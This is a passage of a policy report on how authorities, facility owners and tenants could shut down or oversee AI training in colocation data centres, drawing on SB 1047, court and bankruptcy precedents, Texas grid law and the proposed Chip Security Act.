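A court can order a facility owner to disconnect a tenant, as an American court did in 2009. But the owner's switches stop everything in a rack, hall or site, including work that nobody objects to. An owner that cuts off a tenant without an order may have to pay damages, and if the tenant is bankrupt, a court may hold the owner in contempt. In the Malaysian removals, no order compelled either owner to act and DayOne allowed up to 90 days, so they did not test a forced shutdown.

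### What the facility owner can switch off

The owner cuts the power to one rack by opening the circuit breakers that feed it. Each rack usually has two feeds, so that it keeps running if one fails. A large training run would probably stop, because its chips exchange results after every step. But the tenant could restart the run on the other racks from the last saved copy of the model. In a hall with 125 GB300 racks, the tenant would have lost less than 1% of its computing power.

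The owner can stop everything in a hall by disconnecting its batteries and generators as well as its grid supply. A sudden loss of power can corrupt data that the servers are writing, and some parts may fail when the servers restart, so a full recovery could take days. If the building has no separate switches for each hall, the owner would have to cut off every tenant.

The owner can also unplug the hall's network cables, which immediately stops people outside from using any model that runs there. A training run can continue without the outside connection, although the developer can't monitor it remotely or download the result.

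Refusing the tenant entry does not stop computing, but it prevents the tenant from removing servers and disks or reconnecting the cables. If the refusal lasted for weeks, it would also slow a large cluster, because nobody could replace failed parts.

The times in the table are rough estimates for a site whose staff already know which switches and cables serve the tenant.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Time to reverse | Harm to other tenants | Can the tenant resume elsewhere? |
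|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power to a rack | Minutes | Minutes to hours | None, unless they share the rack | Yes, often in the same hall |
| Cut power to a hall | Minutes | Hours to days | None in a single-tenant hall; severe in a shared one | Yes, from copies stored outside the hall |
| Cut power to a site | Minutes, if generators and batteries are also off | Days | All lose service | Yes, from copies stored off site |
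| Disconnect the network | Minutes | Minutes | Little, if the tenant has its own cables | Only from copies that have already left |
| Refuse entry | Immediate | Immediate | None | Yes, because copies can still leave over the network |

Developers save copies of a model throughout training because hardware often fails. A developer that saves a copy off site every hour would lose at most an hour's work in a shutdown, but it would have to find thousands of connected chips at another site to continue at the same speed.

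Advance notice could give the tenant time to send out a copy. Suppose the copy takes up 15 terabytes, a plausible size for a model with a trillion parameters and the extra data needed to resume training. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, it would leave the building in 20 minutes:

(15 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (10¹¹ bits per second) = 1,200 seconds

An authority that wants to keep the model in the hall should have the owner disconnect the network without warning, then cut the power.

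### What the tenant can switch off

A tenant that administers the servers can be much more selective. It can cancel one training run or close one customer's account and leave the rest alone. It can also let a job save its progress before stopping, so that much less work is lost if the shutdown was a mistake. It can then block the customer's access to the saved copy.

The type of service limits how selectively the tenant can cut off customers. Under a bare-metal contract, the neocloud can usually only reset or switch off whole machines. If it sells through a reseller, it may see one large account and not know which machines serve which customer. If the reseller in the invented hall had 20 customers, the neocloud would need the reseller's help to stop one of them, or would have to cut off all 20.

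The tenant also has a reason to resist, since it would lose the customer's fees. It might claim to have stopped a job that was still running. A facility owner could confirm from its meters that a whole hall had shut down, but could not use them to prove that one job among many had ended.

### SB 1047 and the duty to be able to shut down a customer

California's legislature tried to make companies prepare for such shutdowns. It passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August, but the governor vetoed it the following month. One section would have applied to any person that "operates a computing cluster".

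The bill defined a computing cluster much as Executive Order 14110 had. The definition covered machines that could be used to train AI, were connected by data centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform, in theory, at least 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.

The operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also included a covered model that someone had fine-tuned, or trained further, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency could then have changed the computing thresholds. The operator needed written policies and procedures to:

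- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, business purpose, and means and source of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- validate the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the machines, with dates and times
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
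- implement the "capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" of resources used to train or operate the customer's models

The last duty required an operator to have the capability to carry out a shutdown. The section did not specify when the operator had to use it or who could order a shutdown. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction for a violation of the bill, but an operator with a working shutdown procedure would have met this duty even without ever using the procedure.

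The fines for operators were low. A first violation could cost up to $50,000 and later ones up to $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. A neocloud renting out 13,000 chips at $2 an hour each would earn $50,000 in about two hours.

Before training a covered model, developers also had to be able to stop the training and every copy of the model under their control. They had to describe when they would do so and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The section on cluster operators did not require them to consider such disruption, even though an operator would usually know less than the developer about who depended on the model.

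The bill, on its natural reading, would not have covered a facility owner. A cluster consists of machines, and in colocation the tenant operates them. The facility owner's customer is the neocloud, which uses its own computing resources. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version, describes the companies covered, apart from developers, as "those providing the computing power".

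The legislature probably did not have facility owners in mind, because an owner with no access to the servers could not have carried out most of the duties. A lawyer for the state could still have argued that an owner helps to operate the cluster by supplying the electricity and cooling it needs, and the bill's definition of a person included groups "acting in concert". That argument would have been stronger against an owner that also managed the tenant's servers.

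If the developer had been the tenant, it would have operated the cluster and had no customer to check, so only its own shutdown duty would have applied. If a reseller had stood between the neocloud and the developer, the neocloud could have met the identity requirement by naming the reseller, because the section did not mention a customer's own customers.

The cluster threshold would have left another gap. With H100 servers, the invented hall falls below the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. At the useful rate assumed earlier, 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, a developer using the whole hall would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 260 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $160 million, so the model would be covered. The developer would have had duties under the bill, but the neocloud would not have been required to check the developer or to be able to shut down its computing.

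In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which concerns large developers, according to the title of AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). It did not revive the duties on cluster operators.

### FTC v. Pricewert: an order to data centres

A court has used facility owners to shut down a tenant. In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Pricewert, a hosting company that traded as 3FN. The FTC accused it of knowingly hosting spyware, child sexual abuse material and servers that controlled networks of hijacked computers. On 2 June a federal court in California granted a temporary order without first hearing from Pricewert.

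*Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defines a "Data Center" as anyone who contracts to house other parties' servers and provides supporting infrastructure, "such as power or environmental controls". That definition describes a colocation facility owner almost exactly. A legislator who wanted an AI law to cover facility owners could borrow it and avoid the uncertainty over who "operates" a cluster.

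The court told the data centres to act immediately and without notifying Pricewert. They had to disconnect its equipment from the internet "and all other networks", secure the area around it and suspend Pricewert's access credentials. Network suppliers had to deny it connectivity. The order also let law enforcement agents enter the data centres to check that the owners had complied.

The order covered equipment that Pricewert leased, owned or operated, so nobody had to establish who owned it before acting. It did not expressly require the data centres to cut the power, and one of its aims was to prevent the destruction of data. But in an AI hall, the order's phrase "all other networks" would include the cables between the tenant's servers. A facility owner that followed the wording literally would stop a large training run while leaving the machines switched on.

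The court reached the data centres, which were not defendants, as companies "in active concert or participation" with Pricewert. Under the order, a data centre that continued its services after receiving actual notice would count as one of Pricewert's representatives, whom the order also bound. A facility owner that knew nothing about its tenant's conduct could therefore still have had to act once it received the order.

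To get this order, the FTC had to show that Pricewert was probably violating a federal ban on unfair practices and that delay would cause irreparable harm. It also had to justify acting without notifying Pricewert first. The court found that Pricewert had used shell companies, that the people running it were abroad, and that it was likely to move its content or alert its customers if warned. An authority seeking a similar order against an AI tenant would need evidence of this kind and a law that the tenant was probably breaking, but a large training run is not in itself illegal in the United States.

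The data centres and network suppliers complied with the order, according to a later ruling in the case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Pricewert LLC et al*, published by Justia. Pricewert had equipment at three data centres. FindLaw reported that the order took more than 15,000 websites offline, including some that belonged to customers who had nothing to do with the alleged crimes.

More than 20 third parties asked the court for their data. One, Suren Ter-Saakov, said he and his company were losing thousands of dollars a day. In response, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put an independent receiver in charge of the servers on 15 June, with $25,000 in initial funding from the FTC (*Order Appointing Temporary Receiver*, 2009). The receiver was to return copies of lawful data to customers who had no backup and agreed to pay reasonable copying costs. The data centres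 had to give the receiver full access.

This gave customers a way to recover their files, but it came 13 days after the disconnection. Customers of a neocloud would face a similar delay if an order aimed at one developer disconnected the whole hall. They might lose unfinished training runs as well as access to their data. In Pricewert's case, the authority considered the host itself the wrongdoer, which made it easier to justify disconnecting everything. An honest neocloud with one illegal customer would have a good argument for a narrower order.

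The court later made the ban permanent and told the receiver to liquidate the company's assets, according to the FTC (2010). But disconnecting a host does not necessarily end the activity. When network suppliers cut off McColo, another hosting company in Silicon Valley, in November 2008, spam fell sharply but had rebounded by the following June, as the Associated Press (2009) noted. The developer of a large AI model would probably find it harder to move than spammers do, because it needs far more hardware.

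### The FBI raid on Core IP Networks

Police who seize equipment themselves do not need the facility owner's cooperation, but they may take the wrong machines. On 2 April 2009, FBI agents with a search warrant raided space that Core IP Networks ran in a Dallas data centre. The space held equipment for about 50 businesses. The agents appear to have taken every server in it, according to *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009).

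The FBI was investigating claims by AT&T and Verizon that companies in another Dallas facility, run by Crydon, had defrauded them of millions of minutes of internet telephone traffic. Agents had raided that facility three weeks earlier. Data Center Knowledge reported that the affidavit also mentioned Core IP and its owner, but could not establish why the agents had taken all the equipment from shared sites. The owner denied any illegal activity and said the investigation concerned a former customer that had no equipment there.

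Liquid Motors, which managed inventory for car dealers, was effectively shut down when it lost its servers, and it sued the FBI the same day. In its court filing, quoted in Infowarrior's *When the FBI Raids a Data Center*, the company said that the warrant had not been issued to seize its property, but that agents had taken all its servers and backup tapes. Because the tapes were kept with the servers, the company could not use them to resume work elsewhere.

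An FBI spokesman defended the raids, telling Zetter (2009) that a judge would not have signed a search warrant for a purely civil dispute. That answers the accusation that the FBI was collecting telephone companies' debts, but it does not explain why agents needed the servers of uninvolved businesses.

A facility owner could have helped limit the damage by identifying which racks belonged to which customer. But investigators may not trust an owner who is also under suspicion, and the owner's records would not show whether a suspect was using another tenant's servers. A rented AI server may also serve different customers from one day to the next, so even an accurate plan of the racks might not show who is currently using each machine.

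### Core Scientific, Celsius and the bankruptcy stay

Core Scientific's dispute with the cryptocurrency lender Celsius shows how bankruptcy can delay a shutdown. Celsius owned about 37,500 bitcoin mining machines at Core Scientific's sites. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2022 and refused to pay higher electricity charges that Core Scientific believed it could pass on. Bros (2022), in *Declaration of Michael Bros in Support of the Debtors’ Chapter 11 Petitions*, reports that by December Core Scientific was losing about $29,000 a day on the unpaid charges. Bros was a Core Scientific executive, so his account gives only the company's side.

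A US bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from collecting old debts or taking control of the bankrupt company's property without the court's permission. That property includes rights under contracts and leases. If the neocloud in the invented hall went bankrupt, the stay could prevent the facility owner from terminating the neocloud's contract and the financing vehicle from repossessing the chips.

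Celsius argued that Core Scientific violated the stay even by billing it for increased power costs, according to The Block's *Celsius Mining claims hosting provider Core Scientific violated bankruptcy terms*. Celsius asked the court to hold Core Scientific in contempt and make it perform the contract. Core Scientific denied any violation and asked the court either to let it terminate the contracts or to order Celsius to decide whether to keep them. Meanwhile, Core Scientific had a strong financial reason to switch off the machines but could not safely do so.

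The dispute ended only after Core Scientific filed for bankruptcy too. A bankrupt company can ask the court to let it "reject" a contract, which frees it from its remaining obligations and leaves the other side with a claim for damages. On 28 December, Core Scientific asked to reject the Celsius contracts. Unchained reported that the judge found this did not violate the stay in Celsius's case.

Celsius agreed to the shutdown at the hearing on 3 January 2023, almost six months after it filed for bankruptcy. By then it owed at least $7.8 million for power, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Miner Core Scientific to Shut 37,000 Celsius Rigs* (2023). An order the next day barred anyone from restarting the machines during the transition and required Celsius to collect them within 75 days at its own expense, cryptonewz (2023) reported.

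Some in the mining industry saw the outcome as a precedent for switching off customers during a dispute. The precedent is weak because Celsius consented and Core Scientific had the special powers of a bankrupt company. A solvent facility owner whose bankrupt tenant did not consent would have to ask the tenant's bankruptcy court for relief from the stay.

The form of the contract also matters. Celsius had services agreements, but when a bankrupt landlord rejects a true lease of real estate, US law generally lets the tenant keep the space for the rest of its term. The landlord may stop providing services, and the tenant can deduct the resulting loss from its rent. A neocloud with such a lease might therefore keep its hall but have no electricity to run it.

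The automatic stay in bankruptcy restricts governments less than private creditors. The Bankruptcy Code exempts governments that are enforcing their police or regulatory powers, unless they are trying to collect a money judgment. An authority that ordered the shutdown of a bankrupt neocloud because of illegal AI training could rely on this exemption, but a facility owner acting on its own suspicions could not. Even an owner with an order would be wise to have the authority inform the bankruptcy court, because the exemption does not mention companies that act on a government's behalf.

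### Texas: a statute that plans for disconnection

Texas has created a power to disconnect large electricity users without going to court each time. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) lets the grid operator direct a utility to make a large customer either run its backup generators or reduce its load. The operator may do this in an emergency once it has used nearly all the reserves available through the market.

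The law also prepares for utilities to cut customers off directly. According to Utility Dive, sites of 75 megawatts or more that connect to the Texas grid from January 2026 must install shutoff equipment as a condition of connection. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains that critical users are exempt.

In colocation, the utility's customer is usually the facility owner, which would have to decide which tenants' power to cut. If the invented hall were the whole site, its 18 megawatts would be well below the 75-megawatt threshold, but many AI campuses are large enough to reach it.

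The Texas law is meant to protect the grid, not to stop computing. A data centre that switches to its generators has done what the grid operator needs, and its tenants may not notice any change. An AI shutdown law would have to cover generators and batteries too. But the Texas approach of requiring shutoff equipment before a site connects to the grid would suit AI halls. Giving each hall its own power and network switches during construction is cheaper than separating tenants' supplies later, and it would allow one tenant to be shut down without affecting the others.

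### Uptime guarantees and liability

Colocation customers pay for reliability, so their contracts often guarantee that power will stay on for a very high percentage of the time. A guarantee of 99.999% allows about five minutes of interruption a year. An owner that shut off a hall for one day would interrupt power for more than 270 times as long as that guarantee allows.

The owner's liability for a shutdown depends on the contract. Some contracts, such as H5 Data Centers', limit the customer mostly to service credits, and suspension clauses may allow the shutdown. Under a large lease, the landlord could face a claim for the tenant's lost income. At $2 per chip-hour, the neocloud in the invented hall would lose $624,000 a day. The neocloud's customers might also claim against it for unfinished work.

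A valid court order normally gives the owner a defence, because contract law generally excuses a company from doing something that a court forbids. The Pricewert order did not expressly protect the data centres from customers' claims. The FTC also did not have to deposit money to compensate anyone the order wrongly harmed, because US agencies are exempt from that requirement. SB 1047's section on cluster operators did not protect those operators from customers' claims either.

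The defence would probably cover only what the order requires. If an order named one developer's machines and the owner cut power to the whole hall, other customers could argue that the owner had gone too far. An owner should therefore ask the court to specify which racks, cables or circuits to disconnect. A letter from a regulator that only expresses concern would protect the owner much less, because the owner would still have had a choice.

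The four precedents gave different amounts of protection to whoever carried out the disconnection.

| Precedent | Legal basis | Target | Protection from contract claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricewert | Court order, issued without notice | Pricewert's equipment at any US data centre serving it | The order itself, but no express immunity |
| Core IP Networks | Search warrant | Equipment at a particular site | The owner could argue that it had no choice |
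| Core Scientific and Celsius | Bankruptcy court order and the customer's consent | Celsius's mining machines | Strong, because Celsius agreed |
| Texas SB 6 | Statute and an instruction in a grid emergency | Large electricity users | The owner could cite its legal duty, subject to its contracts |

### When the site is abroad

The Pricewert order applied to data centres and network suppliers in the United States, although the people who controlled Pricewert were in other countries. The court ordered Pricewert and its representatives to bring back funds held abroad, but it did not order any foreign data centre to disconnect a server.

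If the invented hall were in Malaysia and had a Malaysian owner, an American court would normally have no practical way to make the owner cut the power. The US government could ask Malaysia to act under its own law, but Malaysia would need a legal basis for the shutdown. Malaysia's November advice to data centres about the blacklisted companies was not an order. An owner that voluntarily obeyed an American order might be sued in a Malaysian court for breaking the contract, and the court would not have to accept the American order as an excuse.

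An American neocloud in the same hall would be easier to reach. A US court could order it to close a customer's account, and its staff could do so from California without anyone entering the building. If the neocloud were also foreign, US authorities could still restrict its supply of new chips, but the chips already in the hall would keep running until a Malaysian authority or one of the companies involved stopped them.

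## How can the duties be divided between facility owner and tenant?

A law could bind the tenant alone, bind the facility owner and let it pass the duties to the tenant by contract, bind each company for what it controls, or bind the chip supplier. Binding each company for what it controls suits most colocation halls best, because the authority then has two independent sources of information and can have the hall disconnected if the tenant refuses to cooperate. Location checks on the chips would help at sites abroad, but would not show who is using the chips.

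### Binding the tenant alone

The simplest law would place all three duties on the company that runs the servers. In the hypothetical hall, the neocloud would report its chips, identify its customers and stop a customer's work when an authority ordered it to. The facility owner would have no special duties.

The best argument for this design is its precision. Egan and Heim point out that a government can't recall chips once they have been exported, but a company that rents out computing can restrict or end a customer's access at any time. In colocation, the tenant has that power, not the facility owner.

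The law would have to define the duty holder carefully, because the term "tenants" would exclude a developer in its own building, and "cloud providers" would exclude a developer that leases a hall for its own models. A safer definition would cover whoever administers the servers or sells access to them, which would also include the reseller.

The authority would still depend on reports from the company it was supervising. A dishonest neocloud could leave out a customer, and no other company would be required to file a record showing the omission. If the neocloud ignored an order to stop a job, the authority would have to seek a separate order against the facility owner, as the FTC did against Pricewert's data centres.

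### Passing the duty on by contract

A law could instead make the facility owner responsible for the whole hall and have it secure the tenant's cooperation through flow-down clauses. Law firms already recommend such clauses because of export controls. In an advisory on Mondaq that predates the remote-access rule, Greenberg Traurig warns operators that "merely hosted" their tenants' GPU servers not to assume the controls are irrelevant to them. It suggests they find out which GPUs they house, who owns and accesses them, and for what purpose. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value involved, whichever is greater. A cautious owner may therefore follow the advice even if simply housing the servers does not make it liable.

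WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), which mainly covers US sites, recommends checking both tenants and cloud customers from the planning stage. At that point the owner can still put the clauses in its standard contract.

Katten gives the most specific list, but the list addresses data centre owners, operators, lenders and suppliers in general, so the table adapts Katten's clauses to the invented hall.

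| Clause | What it would do in the invented hall | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership statement | The neocloud names its direct and indirect owners and reports changes | A shell company can sign a false statement |
| Use statement | The neocloud states whether its customers train models, and for whom | The facility owner has little evidence to test the answer |
| Ban on restricted use and resale | The neocloud may not supply restricted-country companies, directly or through resellers | Every reseller has to repeat the ban in its own contracts |
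| Audit | An auditor compares the neocloud's statements with its customer records | The records may name only the reseller |
| Suspension and termination | The facility owner may cut off the hall after a breach | Customers who did nothing wrong lose their computing too |

The drafting can reduce some of these weaknesses. The resale ban must cover only restricted customers, because a neocloud's business is selling computing to others. An independent auditor should examine the customer list, since a facility owner that saw it could approach the customers itself. The right to suspend should depend on something the owner can establish, such as a missed deadline for an answer or a written notice from an authority, rather than on "suspected misuse", which the owner would have to guess at.

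Each promise binds only the company that made it. The facility owner can enforce the neocloud's promises, and the neocloud can enforce the reseller's. If the reseller leaves the ban out of its contract with the developer, the developer is not bound by it. The facility owner could still act against the neocloud if their contract made the neocloud responsible for every later customer, but the owner would not learn the developer's name that way.

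A contract can also assign work to the tenant while leaving the legal responsibility with the owner. A Mondaq briefing on data centre investment notes that some countries' critical-infrastructure laws impose duties on operators that "cannot be downstreamed to data center tenants". An operator can require its tenant to help with cybersecurity, but the authority will still hold the operator responsible. A facility owner under a flow-down law for AI computing would be in the same position. It could ask the tenant to cover any fine, but that promise would be worth very little if the tenant were a shell company.

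### Binding each company for what it controls

If the duties were divided, the facility owner would verify the tenant's identity and ownership, report its electricity use and disconnect it when ordered to. The tenant would report its chips, identify its customers, state what they use the chips for and stop individual jobs. German energy law already separates site operators from IT operators in a similar way.

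Both companies would report directly to the authority, using the same reference number for the site. If the neocloud declared far too few servers to account for the facility owner's power figure, the authority could see the mismatch without either company seeing the other's report.

Resellers would report in the same way. The neocloud would name the reseller, the reseller would name the developer, and the authority would link the reports. No company would have to give its customer list to another company in the chain.

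The law could also set the order in which the authority uses its powers. The authority would first tell the reseller or the neocloud to stop the developer's job. If neither did so by the deadline, it would order the facility owner to disconnect the hall's network and then, if necessary, its power. Disconnecting the hall would still harm other customers, but it would happen only after the companies able to stop just that job had failed to do so.

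The law should assign each duty by activity rather than by fixed labels such as "owner" and "tenant", because the division of work varies between sites. A triple-net tenant may run the electrical plant itself, and some facility owners manage servers for their customers. Whoever runs the meters should report power use, and whoever administers the servers should report how they are used. One company may then have several duties.

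### Putting the duty on the chip or its supplier

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would attach the duty to the hardware. The original text, published by the Office of Rep. Huizenga (2025), gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require that advanced chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". A June 2026 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), allows a year and gives the Secretary a qualified duty to require a mechanism that can reliably verify "whether the product has been illegally diverted". The amendment covers chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country, so it would not apply to a chip that never left the United States.

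Suppliers would have some choice of method. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), a Spanish-language account of an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, lists site inspections, sworn company statements and location signals from the chips. In colocation, inspectors would need the facility owner to let them into the building and the tenant to let them reach the racks. The tenant or the hardware owner would have to provide the sworn statements. The tenant would also have to keep the chips connected for the location signals to work.

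In one common design for such signals, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The delay then sets a limit on how far away the chip can be, because light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time / 2

A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres from the server. If the server were in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China but would not distinguish one Johor data centre from another. A tenant could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem nearer without extracting the key.

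The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. A House committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November it was in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker who had to agree, accepted its inclusion in the final package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said the bill had changed little. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

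The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips in BIS audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although it does not prove that the tool can stop a determined smuggler.

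Another objection, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, is that location features could make the chips less secure. Inspections and sworn statements would avoid this risk because they change nothing in the chip. Fleet Intelligence falls in between. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as open-source software on the server that reads data and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Software that only reads data is less dangerous than a remote off switch, but attackers could still target the service that collects the data. The tool can also confirm cryptographically that newer chips are genuine, but it cannot do this for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100s in the invented hall.

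In colocation, Nvidia's requirement adds to the tenant's duties, because the neocloud has to install the software. The facility owner is involved only if Nvidia sends staff to check the site. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply. Nvidia's obvious sanction would be to stop selling them chips.

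Location checks also do not detect remote use. If Alibaba used chips that stayed in Johor, as the New York Times reported, every check would have shown them in a permitted place. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package, includes provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to Eastland. These provisions would complement the location checks, but someone would still have to identify the users.

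The Chip Security Act also would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. An authority could then stop computing without help from the facility owner or the tenant. But a fault in the licensing system, or a successful attack on it, might stop lawful work in many data centres at once.

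### Five difficult cases

The table applies each design to the same five cases. It assumes that a tenant-only law binds resellers too.

| Case | Tenant alone | Contract clauses | Divided duties | Supplier or chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell-company tenant | The suspect reports on itself | A false ownership statement is a ground for termination | The facility owner checks who is paying; the authority compares reports | Finds the chips but not the people behind the tenant |
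| Chain of resellers | Works if every reseller reports honestly | Fails if one reseller omits the clause | The authority joins the reports from each seller | Location checks reveal nothing about users |
| Tenant refuses to answer | Fines, then a separate court order | The facility owner may suspend the hall | The authority orders disconnection | The supplier can withhold new chips |
| Site abroad | Reaches tenants with a presence in the regulating country | Works if the facility owner agrees to the clauses | Needs a law in the host country | Can be a condition of sale anywhere |
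| Developer in its own building | Works, without an outside check | There is no colocation contract | One company has both sets of duties | Works for exported chips |

None of the designs reliably defeats a well-prepared shell company. Divided duties offer the best chance because the facility owner knows who pays the rent and who guarantees the contract. But if the money passed through several companies in different countries, the owner will see only the last one, and the authority would need investigators who could trace the rest.

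When computing is resold, one dishonest company in the chain can hide the real user. A reseller might report a harmless software firm as its customer when the real user is a developer on the Entity List. The joined reports would then show a complete chain with a false name at the end. The authority could check for this by comparing the software firm's income with the cost of the computing it supposedly bought. A firm with annual sales of $1 million could not plausibly rent 13,000 chips at $624,000 a day.

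The designs differ more when the neocloud refuses to answer. Under a tenant-only law, it could pay the fines and keep running the chips. Under contract clauses, the facility owner would have to decide whether to shut down the whole hall and risk a claim for damages. With divided duties, the authority would make that decision. A rule that presumes the supplier's knowledge would make it difficult to sell the neocloud more chips, but a neocloud that had just filled its hall might not need any for years.

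Contracts and conditions of sale can reach further abroad than an American statute on facility owners. A US supplier can require tracking in Malaysia, and a lender can include similar terms in a loan. Dividing the duties between owner and tenant there would require a Malaysian law, perhaps the data centre bill that the government plans to present in 2027. The government would also have to decide whether it wanted the information for its own purposes or was prepared to enforce American restrictions.

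Rules built around colocation are hardest to apply to a developer that owns its building. Egan and Heim leave open whether such a developer must record its own computing. If it must, the records would come from the company under scrutiny. If duties were divided between owner and tenant, the developer would file both reports, so comparing them would prove little. The electricity utility could supply a separate meter reading and the chip supplier could provide its sales records, but inspectors would have to verify the rest. If the developer refused to stop a training run, cutting the grid supply might not be enough, because the developer would also control the generators.

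### Confidentiality, cost, evasion and policing

**Confidentiality.** Tenants have legitimate reasons to keep their customers' names secret. A rival could use a customer list to win business, and a developer may not want others to know when it is training a new model. Dividing the duties protects these names better than contract clauses do, because each seller reports to the authority rather than to its own supplier. The law should still limit which officials may see the reports and how long the government may keep them. A neocloud could report without new monitoring, whereas a facility owner required to report on end users would have to start collecting information about them.

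**Burden on small operators.** A retail colocation site may have hundreds of customers and no compliance department. Exempting customers below a set number of kilowatts would spare the operator most of the work. A customer with 300 kilowatts for its equipment could run two GB300 racks, which together have 7.8 to 8.6 million TPP, depending on how BIS counts them, safely below the remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million. The authority would have to lower the kilowatt limit as chips became more efficient.

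**Spreading work over several sites.** A developer could rent 400 H100s from each of three unconnected neoclouds. Each rental would fall below the remote-access rule's threshold, but together they would total 19 million TPP, well above it. Katten advises companies to track computing by customer group across linked sites, but this would not show them what a customer rents from a competitor. Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate against this kind of evasion, with government guidance on how to share information without breaking competition law. Reporting to one authority would avoid most of the competition-law problem, because the authority could add up the rentals itself.

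Spreading a large training run across sites would also slow it down, because many chips would have to wait for each other's results to arrive over slow connections. Smaller experiments and inference are much easier to divide. Combining reports would make evasion harder but wouldn't prevent it, since a developer that used a different shell company for each rental might still go unnoticed.

The most serious objection to making facility owners police their tenants is that owners would have to judge conduct they cannot see. An owner with little evidence and a possibly large penalty would have a reason to evict any tenant with a suspicious name or a Chinese shareholder. Contract clauses that put all the liability on the owner make this more likely. Dividing the duties would limit the owner to checks it can perform and leave decisions about the use of the chips to the authority.

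This would not stop owners from dropping tenants for commercial reasons, as Bridge and DayOne apparently did, but it could make the process fairer. A tenant under a formal order would know what it was accused of and could challenge it, whereas Megaspeed lost its place at Bridge without any public explanation.

### What the law would have to add

Each design needs different changes to existing law or contracts. A tenant-only law would have to let inspectors enter the hall and require the facility owner to admit them. Flow-down clauses would need a statute entitling facility owners to insist on them, because a large tenant could otherwise choose a less demanding landlord. For location checks, the law should forbid users from disabling the software or moving a chip to avoid a check. It should also restrict what the supplier may do with the data, because Nvidia could learn a good deal from the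 location records of a neocloud customer that might also be buying chips from Nvidia's competitors.

A reporting duty should expressly override confidentiality terms. To let an authority investigate without warning the tenant, the law would also have to forbid the advance notice that some contracts require. This ban should last only for a limited time, or a tenant might never have the chance to correct a mistaken report.

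Divided duties and contract clauses both need to protect parties that suspend service in good faith. A facility owner that follows an official order should not have to compensate the tenant or its customers for the interruption. The same protection should cover a neocloud that closes an account on the authority's instructions. An owner should not be protected if it goes beyond the order, or if it uses a false suspicion to remove a tenant and re-let the hall at a higher rent.

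The customers of an honest neocloud would still need a remedy. A court or tribunal could review each disconnection within a few days, and the authority could compensate uninvolved customers if it had made an avoidable mistake. The risk of paying compensation would give officials a financial reason to prefer the narrowest effective order. The law should also state that a facility owner carrying out a regulatory order has the same exemption from a bankruptcy stay as the government that issued the order.

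Contracts already signed are a separate problem because they last so long. If new duties applied only to new contracts, Fluidstack's ten-year leases from 2025 could remain exempt until the mid-2030s. Asking the parties to renegotiate would let a tenant demand lower rent in return for its consent. It would be better for the statute to add the necessary terms to every existing colocation contract after a transition period, leaving the rent and length unchanged.

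The statute would also have to settle who pays, because existing contracts such as CoreWeave's and H5's treat the cost of new laws differently. The simplest rule would be for each company to pay for its own duties, with the facility owner free to pass on the cost of extra switches or meters that serve only one tenant. The added terms should also bind any lender or guarantor that takes over a contract. Otherwise, Google could take over Fluidstack's space in a hall without the reporting duties.
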